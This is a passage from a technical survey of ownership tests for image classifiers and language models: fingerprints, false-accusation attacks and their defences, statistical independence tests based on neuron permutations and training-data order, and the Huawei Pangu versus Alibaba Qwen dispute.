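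Zhu and colleagues designed Holmes to account for models that share a public base. The owner makes two comparison models. The first is the protected model after further training on altered, deliberately mislabelled versions of the pictures it had learned best. This training disrupts what the model learned from those pictures but leaves its general abilities intact. To make the second, the owner fine-tunes the protected model's public base on their own pictures, leaving out the half that the protected model had learned best.

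For each of the best-learned pictures, the owner subtracts the first comparison model's output from the protected model's and from the second comparison model's. The owner then trains a small classifier to tell these two kinds of difference apart. The second comparison model gives the classifier an example of a network that shares the public base but lacks what the protected model learned from those pictures. To check a suspect, the owner subtracts the first comparison model's output from the suspect's and uses the classifier to determine which kind of difference the result resembles.

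This is a better comparison than networks trained from scratch. In the main experiments, however, the independent model was easier to clear of theft than B's would be, because it started from a different version of the public network and was fine-tuned on other pictures.

### A simple test that does as well

Godinot and colleagues tested how much the complicated methods gain over their simple check for shared mistakes on ordinary pictures. They call this check the Anna Karenina heuristic, after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Good classifiers likewise agree when they are right, but each tends to make its own mistakes.

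A query clears the suspect if the suspect gives a different label on a randomly chosen mistake. For an honest model, the probability of this is at least (δ − e′)/e, the lower bound from the previous section, so a higher bound means better protection.

Suppose A's and B's models are each 90 per cent accurate (e = e′ = 0.10) and disagree on 15 per cent of inputs (δ = 0.15). The bound is then 0.05/0.10, so each query has at least a 50 per cent chance of clearing B. If the pictures were chosen at random from the whole set, the chance would be only 15 per cent.

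If A requires a match on ten mistakes drawn at random, the chance that B passes for a copy is at most 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. An exact copy always matches, but an altered copy that repeats 90 per cent of the mistakes would match on all ten only 35 per cent of the time, so A again has to choose between missed thefts and false alarms.

The bound holds for any two models, whether or not one comes from the other. An extracted copy that is 90 per cent accurate and disagrees with the original on 15 per cent of inputs has the same chance of being cleared as an honest competitor with the same figures. An honest competitor may disagree with the original on less than 15 per cent of inputs, and at 10 per cent the bound is zero.

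Godinot and colleagues compared the heuristic with published methods on two existing benchmarks, ModelReuse and SACBench, using 100 queries. The table shows the share of derived models each method caught with a false alarm rate below 5 per cent. SAC, the method introduced with SACBench, measures the similarity between a model's answers to different pictures.

| How the thief made the model | IPGuard | SAC | Shared mistakes | Random ordinary pictures |
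|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights stored less precisely | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transfer to a new dataset | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Pruning | 94% | 92% | 91% | 71% |
| Extraction from probabilities | 64% | 81% | 78% | 46% |
| Extraction from labels | 12% | 59% | 46% | 7% |
| Adversarial extraction from labels | 2% | 100% | 92% | 6% |

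The simple heuristic came close to the best method for every kind of theft except extraction from labels, and it did much better than IPGuard on all three kinds of extraction. It also combines well with boundary methods. Starting IPGuard's search from the protected model's mistakes instead of other pictures raised its detection rate on ModelReuse by about 10 percentage points.

Random ordinary pictures were enough to detect every fine-tuned copy on these benchmarks, so detecting those copies doesn't show that a boundary method works better than a trivial one. IPGuard did much worse on fine-tuned copies in the later comparison with AnaFP. The copies may have differed, but the choice of independent models probably matters too. Godinot and colleagues note that a benchmark's unrelated pairs can be networks trained on different datasets, which are much easier to tell apart than networks trained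 on the same one.

To see why SACBench looked so easy, they measured how often the two models in each pair gave different labels on the protected model's mistakes. The derived and independent pairs were clearly separated in SACBench, which had little variety among its models, but overlapped considerably in ModelReuse. SAC and the shared-mistakes heuristic both did especially well on SACBench, whose models differ most clearly on the kind of pictures these two methods use.

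## When the accuser cheats

A fingerprint test relies on company A to make its test points honestly. The images and labels that A submits to a judge don't reveal how A found them. A dishonest company could submit images that nearly every classifier gets wrong in the same way, and company B's classifier would match on them even if it weren't a copy.

Such images exist because adversarial examples transfer between networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports that a fairly large share of the examples made for one network fooled others trained from scratch with different starting weights, different designs or entirely separate data. A match also requires the same wrong label, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) found that models fooled by the same example often agree on its label. The 2014 paper suggests that this happens because networks trained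 for one task all partly resemble the same simple linear classifier.

### What A registers, and when

Liu and colleagues describe a claim procedure, involving an accuser, a suspect and a judge, that covers the 16 ownership tests they surveyed. Before any dispute, the accuser chooses a set of test points with their expected labels and computes a cryptographic commitment to its identity, its model and the points. A commitment is a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but makes it practically impossible to change them later. The accuser gets a timestamp for the code, for example by posting it on a public board that records dates.

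In a dispute, the accuser hands over the contents and the judge checks four things:

- The accuser's own model gives the expected labels on enough of the points.
- The suspect model does so too.
- The contents fit the commitment.
- The accuser's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

The judge needs only query access to the suspect model, and its owner need not know about the test.

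Suppose A registers its fingerprint in March, B releases its classifier in June, and A accuses B in September. Without the timestamp, A could study B's classifier in the summer and pick images on which the two classifiers agree. *MeMark* (2026) demonstrates this kind of forgery on a watermark that stores 32 bits inside a network. On a network without the watermark, a key chosen at random matched 13 bits, short of the 22 required, but a claimant who inspected the network first could choose a key that matched all 32.

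A timestamp from March rules this out, because B's classifier did not exist yet. But A could still have prepared points that match almost any classifier for the task, since A can make those without seeing B's.

A could also register many fingerprints and present whichever one happens to match, a risk that *MeMark* mentions. If each fingerprint independently had a 1 per cent chance of matching B's classifier by accident, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 matched. The judge therefore needs to know how many fingerprints A registered.

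Most published methods do not explicitly require a timestamp. Liu and colleagues added one to make cheating as hard as possible, then tested whether an accuser could still cheat.

### How often false claims succeed

The dishonest accuser in the experiments follows the procedure except when making the test points. With conferrable examples, an honest owner looks for wrong labels that extracted copies repeat and independent models do not. The dishonest accuser drops the second condition and favours images that several independently trained networks get wrong. The changes to the images are visible, but a person can still recognise them.

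Liu and colleagues tried this on four watermarks and two fingerprints, with 100 points each. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in the hardest case for the accuser, where its network and the innocent one had different designs and were trained on different halves of the data. The middle columns give the threshold under each of the three rules from the previous section. All figures are percentages.

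| Method under attack | Highest independent | Average | Lowest extracted | Innocent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi (watermark: wrong labels for unrelated images) | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE (watermark tied to features of ordinary images) | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Li (watermark hidden in ordinary-looking images) | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| DAWN (watermark: wrong answers to some customers' queries) | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
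| Conferrable examples (fingerprint) | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Dataset inference (fingerprint) | 90.0 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 |

The last column gives the matching rate, except for dataset inference, where it gives a normalised difference between the scores of private and public pictures.

There were seven settings: three on CIFAR-10, three on ten categories of ImageNet, and one on Amazon's commercial image service, Rekognition. With six methods, that makes 42 combinations. The innocent model's average score over five runs exceeded the highest rate for independent models in all 42, and the lowest rate for extracted models in 35.

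Six of the seven failures involve Li's watermark, for which the threshold under the strictest rule was 100 per cent. No model can exceed that, and a thief could escape by changing a single answer. The seventh is DAWN in the case shown above. The paper's text mentions only Li's watermark as an exception.

The 42 pieces of evidence are not all separate, because Adi, Li and the conferrable examples share the same adversarial images, so their matching rates are identical. Those images are untargeted, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) defines as aiming for any wrong label. EWE and DAWN required targeted images, which aim for a particular wrong label. Untargeted images worked better on CIFAR-10, where different networks tended to make the same mistake. On ImageNet the networks made different mistakes, and the innocent model matched on 72.6 per cent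 of the untargeted images and 87.6 per cent of the targeted ones.

For the claim against Rekognition, Liu and colleagues trained a network on CelebA, a public collection of faces, without knowing Amazon's training data or network design. Rekognition matched on about 68 per cent of the points, above the thresholds for all five methods that use matching rates. But the task had only two labels, so any model that got a picture wrong gave the expected wrong answer, which makes a false match easier than with ten categories.

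A cheating accuser can succeed with a weaker model than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, a network with 75 per cent accuracy was enough to accuse one with 86 per cent under the average rule, whichever of the six methods the judge used. However, the accuser needs data similar to the suspect's, so developers who train on rare or private data may be safer, although the experiments did not test this.

None of the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet settings covered B's situation, in which B shares both A's design and its data. The result would probably be worse for B, because sharing either one alone raised the innocent CIFAR-10 network's matching rate on the untargeted images from 94.3 per cent to at least 98 per cent.

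### Does this apply to IPGuard?

Liu and colleagues did not run the attack on IPGuard, but they argue that it is vulnerable in the same way as the conferrable examples, because the accuser again submits images that its own model gets wrong. This is convincing if the judge checks only the labels. A stricter judge could also look at the logits of the accuser's model. An honest IPGuard search stops as soon as the new label leads by about k, so a much larger lead would be suspicious. But the accuser chooses k, so it could justify a large lead by picking a large k.

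Some other fingerprints compare two models' full outputs instead of looking for shared mistakes. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked three of these with easy pictures that every competent classifier labels correctly and confidently. With ModelDiff, the easy pictures made independent models look closer to the protected model than real copies were on average. With Zest, independent models were still 20 to 36 per cent farther away than copies. SAC's results hardly changed, but on one of the two datasets it had barely separated copies from independent models even before the attack.

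### Checks by a judge

The judge, rather than A, could make the test points if a dispute arises. For a fingerprint, A then has to commit only its model in advance. A has to trust the judge with the model, and the judge needs the skill and computing power to run the method. This approach does not work for dataset inference, because A could have manipulated the training data beforehand. Honestly made points would also still cause false alarms.

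Alternatively, A could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the prescribed program. The proof would have to cover the training of A's model as well as the search for points, since A could otherwise prepare a model that yields misleading points. Liu and colleagues think such a proof would take far too much computation.

The preferred defence is for the judge to train several independent models and run A's points on them. If the test flags all of these models as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. The judge needs suitable training data for this. The judge also has to limit or charge for claims, because A could use repeated claims to learn about the judge's models and design points that avoid matching them. The check also depends on the timestamp, because without one A could make points that match only B's classifier, and testing the judge's models would not expose the cheating.

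Rejecting a claim only if all the independent models match is too lenient. Suppose A's points would flag 90 per cent of innocent classifiers. The chance that they flag all ten of the judge's models is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. This unfair fingerprint would therefore pass the check about two times in three. The judge should instead use the independent models to estimate the false alarm rate of A's fingerprint. If that rate has to be low, the judge will need many more than ten models.

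Innocent developers could protect themselves with adversarial training, but this puts the burden on the wrong party. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered an innocent model's matching rate from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent. That is below the average threshold for conferrable examples (57.5) but above the average threshold for Adi's watermark (29.0). The model's accuracy also fell from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent, and adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

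A could also use records of its training as proof of ownership. However, Chang, Jiang and colleagues report in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025) that simple attacks quickly broke earlier schemes of this kind, and they propose a more secure one. Asokan, a co-author of the false-claims paper, said in a 2025 talk, *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, that the robustness of ownership tests against false accusations "needs improvement".

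### Choosing the answer before the questions

Shao and colleagues argue that accusers can make false claims because they are free to register whatever answers their test points produce. In FIT-Print, the owner first chooses a target pattern of 256 bits, each +1 or −1, such as a logo reduced to 16 by 16 black and white squares. The owner then searches for images that make the protected model reproduce the pattern, and registers the model, the images and the pattern with a timestamp.

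The method has two versions. In FIT-ModelDiff, each bit comes from a pair of images, a photograph and a slightly altered copy of it. If p and q are the lists of probabilities that the model gives for the two images, the bit is the sign of

v = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) − cos(π/8)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have no label in common. The bit is +1 if the similarity is above cos(π/8), about 0.92, which means the alteration hardly changes the model's output, and −1 if the similarity is below that. Suppose the model gives the photograph probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". If it gives the altered copy 0.8 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.99 and the bit is +1. If it gives 0.4 and 0.6, the similarity is 0.64 and the bit is −1.

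To find the alterations, the software lowers

L = Σᵢ max(0, 0.01 − vᵢFᵢ)

where Fᵢ is the target for bit i. A bit stops contributing once its v has the right sign and a size of at least 0.01. The search also penalises large alterations and includes several altered copies of the model, so that the pattern survives fine-tuning and pruning.

The other version, FIT-LIME, divides an image into 256 blocks. It hides random groups of blocks, measures how uncertain the model's answers become, and fits a linear formula that gives each block an importance score. The signs of the scores are the bits.

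A suspect counts as derived if at most 80 of its 256 bits are wrong. Shao and colleagues set this limit by assuming that an independent model gets each bit right with a probability of one half, like a coin toss. The probability of a false alarm would then be

Σ (d = 0 to 80) C(256, d) / 2²⁵⁶ < 10⁻⁹

where C(256, d) is the number of ways to choose which d bits are wrong.

The tests covered four protected models: a MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-18 trained on pictures of flowers, and the same two designs trained on pictures of dogs. The table shows the share of models that each method flagged. Both versions of FIT-Print had the same results.

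| Models tested | Number | IPGuard | ModelDiff | FIT-Print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned copies | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned copies | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extracted models | 8 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Copies transferred to another task | 12 | not applicable | 100% | 100% |
| Independent comparisons | 144 | 30.6% | 4.0% | 0% |

The 144 independent comparisons involve only 48 models, all copies of the four protected models. Each copy was tested against the fingerprints of the other three. Every pair differed in original design, training data or both, so the experiment does not cover B's defence.

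Shao and colleagues also tested a dishonest accuser, who adds independent models to the search to find images that would produce the pattern on those models too. The error rates of independent models hardly changed and all stayed above the threshold. This is encouraging, but there is no formal proof that a better attack would fail.

In FIT-ModelDiff, A could also cheat by leaving photographs unaltered. The two images in each pair would then be identical and the bit would be +1 for every classifier, so a pattern of mostly +1s could match almost any classifier. To prevent this, the registrar would have to refuse such patterns or assign A's pattern. Some fingerprints for language models already restrict the owner's choice. In *iSeal* (2025), the judge assigns the queries and responses, and *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) uses cryptography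 to bind each prompt to a response from a fixed list. Both train the fingerprint into the model, as a watermark does.

The coin assumption fails when a service returns only labels. Independent models then got an average of 36.9 per cent of FIT-ModelDiff's bits wrong, instead of 50. If each bit were wrong with that probability, independently of the others, about 3.5 per cent of innocent models would have 80 or fewer wrong bits. The experiment produced no false alarms with labels alone, but 3.5 per cent is far higher than the one in a billion expected under the coin assumption.

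Making the images for a ResNet-18 takes about 20 minutes with FIT-ModelDiff and four with FIT-LIME, not counting the time to prepare the altered copies. The harder requirement is a trustworthy institution to register models and fingerprints, which does not exist yet. Shao and colleagues suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could do this.

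## Tests with a known false alarm rate

Company A can only estimate how often a boundary test would flag an innocent developer's model, and the estimate depends on which innocent models it tries. Two kinds of test for language models avoid this dependence by using random choices from training, whose probabilities are known. One compares the weights of two models and relies on their random starting values. The other queries the suspect model and relies on the random order of Company A's training data.

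### Shuffling the neurons

The software draws the starting weights of all neurons in a hidden layer from the same distribution, so neuron 5 was as likely to get neuron 9's starting weights as its own. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, as in the earlier example of the absolute-value network. A's training was therefore equally likely to end with the same neurons in any other order.

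*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this symmetry. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models started from independent random weights. If so, B's model has no connection with the order of A's neurons, and it should resemble A's model no more with those neurons in their real order than with them shuffled. A copy usually keeps the order, so shuffling A's neurons destroys the resemblance.

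Suppose A's network has three hidden neurons with incoming weights 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, and B's has 1.0, −0.5 and 0.3. The squared differences add up to 0.03. A's weights can stand in five other orders, which give sums between 0.99 and 3.93, so the real order fits best. If the networks were independent, this would happen one time in six, which is weak evidence. Real layers have thousands of neurons and far too many orders to try, so the software tries a random sample of T shuffles and calculates

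p = (1 + number of shuffled versions at least as similar to B's model as the real one) / (T + 1)

The p-value is the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the real pair is more similar than all 99 shuffled pairs, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four of the 99 are at least as similar, p = 0.05. For independent models, the real pair is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1 to 100. A can therefore limit its false alarm rate to 1 per cent, without a reference pool, by accusing only when p = 0.01.

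Unlike the p-values in dataset inference, this one accounts for the random start, which is what distinguishes B's honest model from A's.

### A faster calculation

Reaching p = 0.001 this way takes 999 shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a quicker method, which pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other and checks whether the pairs have the same position in their layers. The measure is the rank correlation

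r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of neurons and dᵢ is the difference in position for pair i. If the software pairs neurons 1 to 5 with neurons 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and r is 0.8. With independent models, every pairing is equally likely, so r converts directly into a p-value.

Each layer gives its own p-value, and Fisher's method combines them by adding their logarithms, so moderate evidence from many layers can add up to strong evidence. If each of 32 layers gave p = 0.2, the combined p-value would be about 0.0015.

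### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that every order of the neurons is equally likely at the start. It also assumes that training treats all neurons alike, so shuffling them before training has the same effect as shuffling them afterwards. Standard initialisation and the usual training methods, including SGD and Adam, meet these conditions. A method that set each neuron's learning rate by its position would break the second condition. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also breaks its strict form, but Zhu and colleagues prove a second version of the result that covers dropout.

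Only one of the two models has to meet the conditions. If A knows that its own model meets them, it can rely on the p-value without trusting B's account of how B's model was trained. The p-value is also valid regardless of the training data.

A thief can make this test miss a stolen model by shuffling the model's neurons, which doesn't change the model's output or the test's false alarm rate. The neuron tests also require both models to have the same design.

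To deal with these problems, Zhu and colleagues developed a more robust test. In many language models, each hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a function to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other. The software pairs the neurons of the two models twice, once for each sum, and measures how well the two pairings agree. If a thief has shuffled a copy's neurons, both pairings should reveal the same shuffle. There is no obvious reason why the pairings would match for independent models, but there is no proof that they won't. The robust test's results are therefore not true p-values, and only experiments can show whether they behave like p-values.

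### Results on related and independent models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models that share the design of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama models. These models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are independent. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2.

| Model compared with Llama 2 | Relation | p-value from 99 shuffles | p-value from pairing neurons by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
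| Llama 1 | Independent | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | Independent | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Each method gave all 69 related pairs the lowest p-value it could produce. This held even for Llemma, whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third as many as were used to train Llama 2. The pairing test also linked Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

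Comparing outputs was less reliable. Llama 2's next-token predictions were closer to those of Llama 1 and Amber than to those of Code Llama, although only Code Llama derives from Llama 2. Earlier researchers had also found the raw distance between two models' weights unreliable. Zhu and colleagues converted the same kind of distance into p-values, which separated the related pairs from the independent ones, probably because the shuffles put the distances on a common scale.

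The robust test gave values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all related pairs. For the independent pairs, its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. This result is encouraging but can't confirm a very low false alarm rate. Testing 141 separate innocent models without a false alarm would still leave an upper bound of about 2 per cent on that rate, and these 141 pairs come from only 21 models in six families.

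Zhu and colleagues also tried to defeat the robust test by replacing one layer of Vicuna at a time with a wider layer, trained from scratch to imitate the original layer. The test still recognised all 32 replaced layers. The weakest result, a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶, came from a replacement that imitated the original poorly.

### The same data, a different random start

The closest check on B's defence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained two 7-billion-weight models with the OLMo design on the same data, but with independent starting weights and data orders. They compared the models at four points during training.

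| Training tokens | Distance, 99 shuffles | Pairing by weights | Pairing by neuron activity | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.07 | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.93 | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.64 | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.027 |

Only one of the 16 values is below 0.05, about as many as expected by chance. No test gave a value close to the tiny ones for related models. For the three tests with a proof, the mathematics already predicts this result.

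The experiment matters more for the robust test, whose values fell at every step. Four unrelated random numbers would fall in order one time in 24, so the decline may be due to chance. The experiment also covered only one pair of models, and its 18 billion tokens are less than 1 per cent of Llama 2's training. Training such a pair for longer would show whether the decline continues.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, ran a similar check with a different weight test. They trained four models with 291 million weights each, using two seeds and two sets of text. Their test linked the models that shared a seed, despite their different training text. They found no significant link between models with different seeds, even when the training text was the same.

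Their test compares embeddings, the tables in which a language model stores a list of n numbers for each token. The software finds the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's, then looks for a reordering of the columns that resembles this rotation. The resemblance, c, has a maximum of n. The p-value is approximately

n! × exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for the possible reorderings. With n = 896, c must exceed about 102 for the formula to give a value below 1.

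Zhang and Goldstein erased the embeddings of a small Qwen model from Alibaba and retrained it with a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, which was not significant, but after 3.3 billion it had risen to 179.6, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The other weights still came from the original model, so retraining aligned the new embeddings with them.

These tiny p-values depend on the assumption that all rotations are equally likely for independent models. Zhang and Goldstein prove this when one of the tables still has its random starting values, but training with Adam does not treat all rotations alike. Their test still classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for language model fingerprints, using a threshold they had set without adjusting it to known pairs.

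### Using the order of the training data

If B offers its model only as a service, A can't compare weights. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead use another random choice, the order of A's training data. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a language model remembers text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. A model derived from A's should therefore predict A's late training texts slightly better than the early ones. An independent model should not show this pattern, even if it was trained on exactly the same texts, because it was trained on them in a different order.

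A takes a random sample of its training passages and obtains the probability that B's model gives to each. Some passages are easy for any model, so A also needs a reference model known to be independent of its own training run. The score for passage x is

log(probability of x under B's model / probability of x under the reference model)

A then calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the positions of the passages in its training run. This correlation has a known distribution if B's model is independent and A shuffled its data properly, so A can convert the result into a p-value.

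The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so A needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages gives a p-value of 0.16, which is too high to count as evidence. Over a million passages, the same correlation gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 from OLMo. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but four of the Pythia models, and below 10⁻⁴ for all the OLMo models. The four exceptions were among the smallest models tested. Three of them had also become much worse than the original at predicting ordinary text, so a thief who weakened the evidence this way would have been left with a worse model.

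The test did not link unrelated models to the Pythia training orders. It also exposed an apparent labelling error. One public Pythia model was supposed to have been trained on deduplicated data, but its answers followed the order of the full dataset (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

A test that only compares outputs would have led to a false accusation. Two Pythia models trained independently on similar data had a similarity score of 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and its own fine-tuned copy. Judged against a set of models from other developers, the score of 0.80 had a p-value of about one in 100,000. This p-value was wrong because the other developers' models did not represent independent models trained on similar data.

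### Queries and records

For most of these results, Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each for Pythia and at least a million for OLMo, according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives smaller amounts. If a service returns text without probabilities, A can submit the start of a passage and check whether the model continues it correctly. With one attempt on each of three million passages, this test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model.

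They estimate that a test with eight million short passages would have cost about $179 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025. Under their assumptions, the test would require 56 million requests, which a provider could easily notice or block. IPGuard's 100 queries would have cost about one cent on Amazon's service.

A must also have kept a record of its training order, and many companies don't want to reveal their training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A judge would need proof that A made the record before A could query B's model. Otherwise A could sort the articles by how well B's model predicts them and present the result as its training order.

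Two versions of the test need only text from B's model, with no queries. One looks for phrases shared with A's training data and needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. The other retrains the last part of A's model on reshuffled data and checks whether B's text fits the original better than the retrained versions. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but this figure is approximate and results varied widely.

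### Comparison with boundary tests

| | Boundary points | Shuffled neurons | Training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect model | Labels | All weights | Probabilities, or many text answers |
| What A needs besides its own model | Reference models to set the threshold | Nothing | Its training order and an independent reference model |
| Queries | About 100 | None | Usually 100,000 or more |
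| Basis of the false alarm rate | Trials on known models | Random starting weights | Random order of the data |
| Extracted models | Sometimes recognised | Count as independent | Not tested |

A very low p-value from the neuron test is strong evidence that models A and B did not start from independent random weights, but it does not show which model came first. The p-value would also be very low if both models were fine-tuned from the same public model, or if B happened to use the same seed as A. The test would not detect a thief who trained a model on A's answers from new random weights, because it counts such a model as independent.

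The training-order test can refute the claim that B's model is independent of A's training run. If both companies started from the same public model, A could run the test with the order of its own fine-tuning data, which B's model should not reflect unless it derives from A's. Fine-tuning sets are often small, though, so the correlation might be too weak to detect.

Image classifiers also have interchangeable neurons, so the neuron test should work on them in principle. Training order may be harder to use, because they are often trained on the same pictures hundreds of times, in a new order each time. In an experiment with a tiny language model trained for ten passes over its data, mainly the last four or five orders left a clear trace.

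### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei open-sourced Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. A few days later, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had "upcycled" the smaller model, using its weights to initialise the larger one and then continuing the training.

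Their fingerprint consists of the standard deviation of the weights in each layer, calculated separately for four kinds of weight matrix, so each model has four lists of numbers. The software correlates each list with the matching list from the other model. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. The lab said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). On the news site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code and labelled it properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.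 The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, but not that it reused weights.

A correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B is strong evidence of copying only if independent models rarely score as high. Yoon and colleagues compared only 12 models. Most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, and some within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Even if none of the ten other models resembled Qwen2.5-14B as closely as Pangu did, the upper bound on the false alarm rate would be about 26 per cent.

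An ordinary p-value for the correlation would not solve this, because it assumes that unrelated models have a correlation of around zero, and here the typical value was well above that. Models of similar design may show similar trends from the first layer to the last, and a shared trend is enough to produce a high correlation. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 have a correlation of 0.9.

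The accusers' original project page disappeared, but sweetsky123 uploaded it again in *LLM-Fingerprint*. There, the accusers concede that one or two overlaps can be coincidences, but argue that Pangu and Qwen have too many, including similar patterns in other kinds of weights. These similarities strengthen the case, but they may share a cause, so one can't multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

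Zhang and Goldstein report that the measure classified 99.6 per cent of model pairs correctly on LeaFBench. But they object that it produces a similarity score rather than a p-value, so someone has to choose a threshold using models of known origin. The February 2026 version of their paper still listed Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin.
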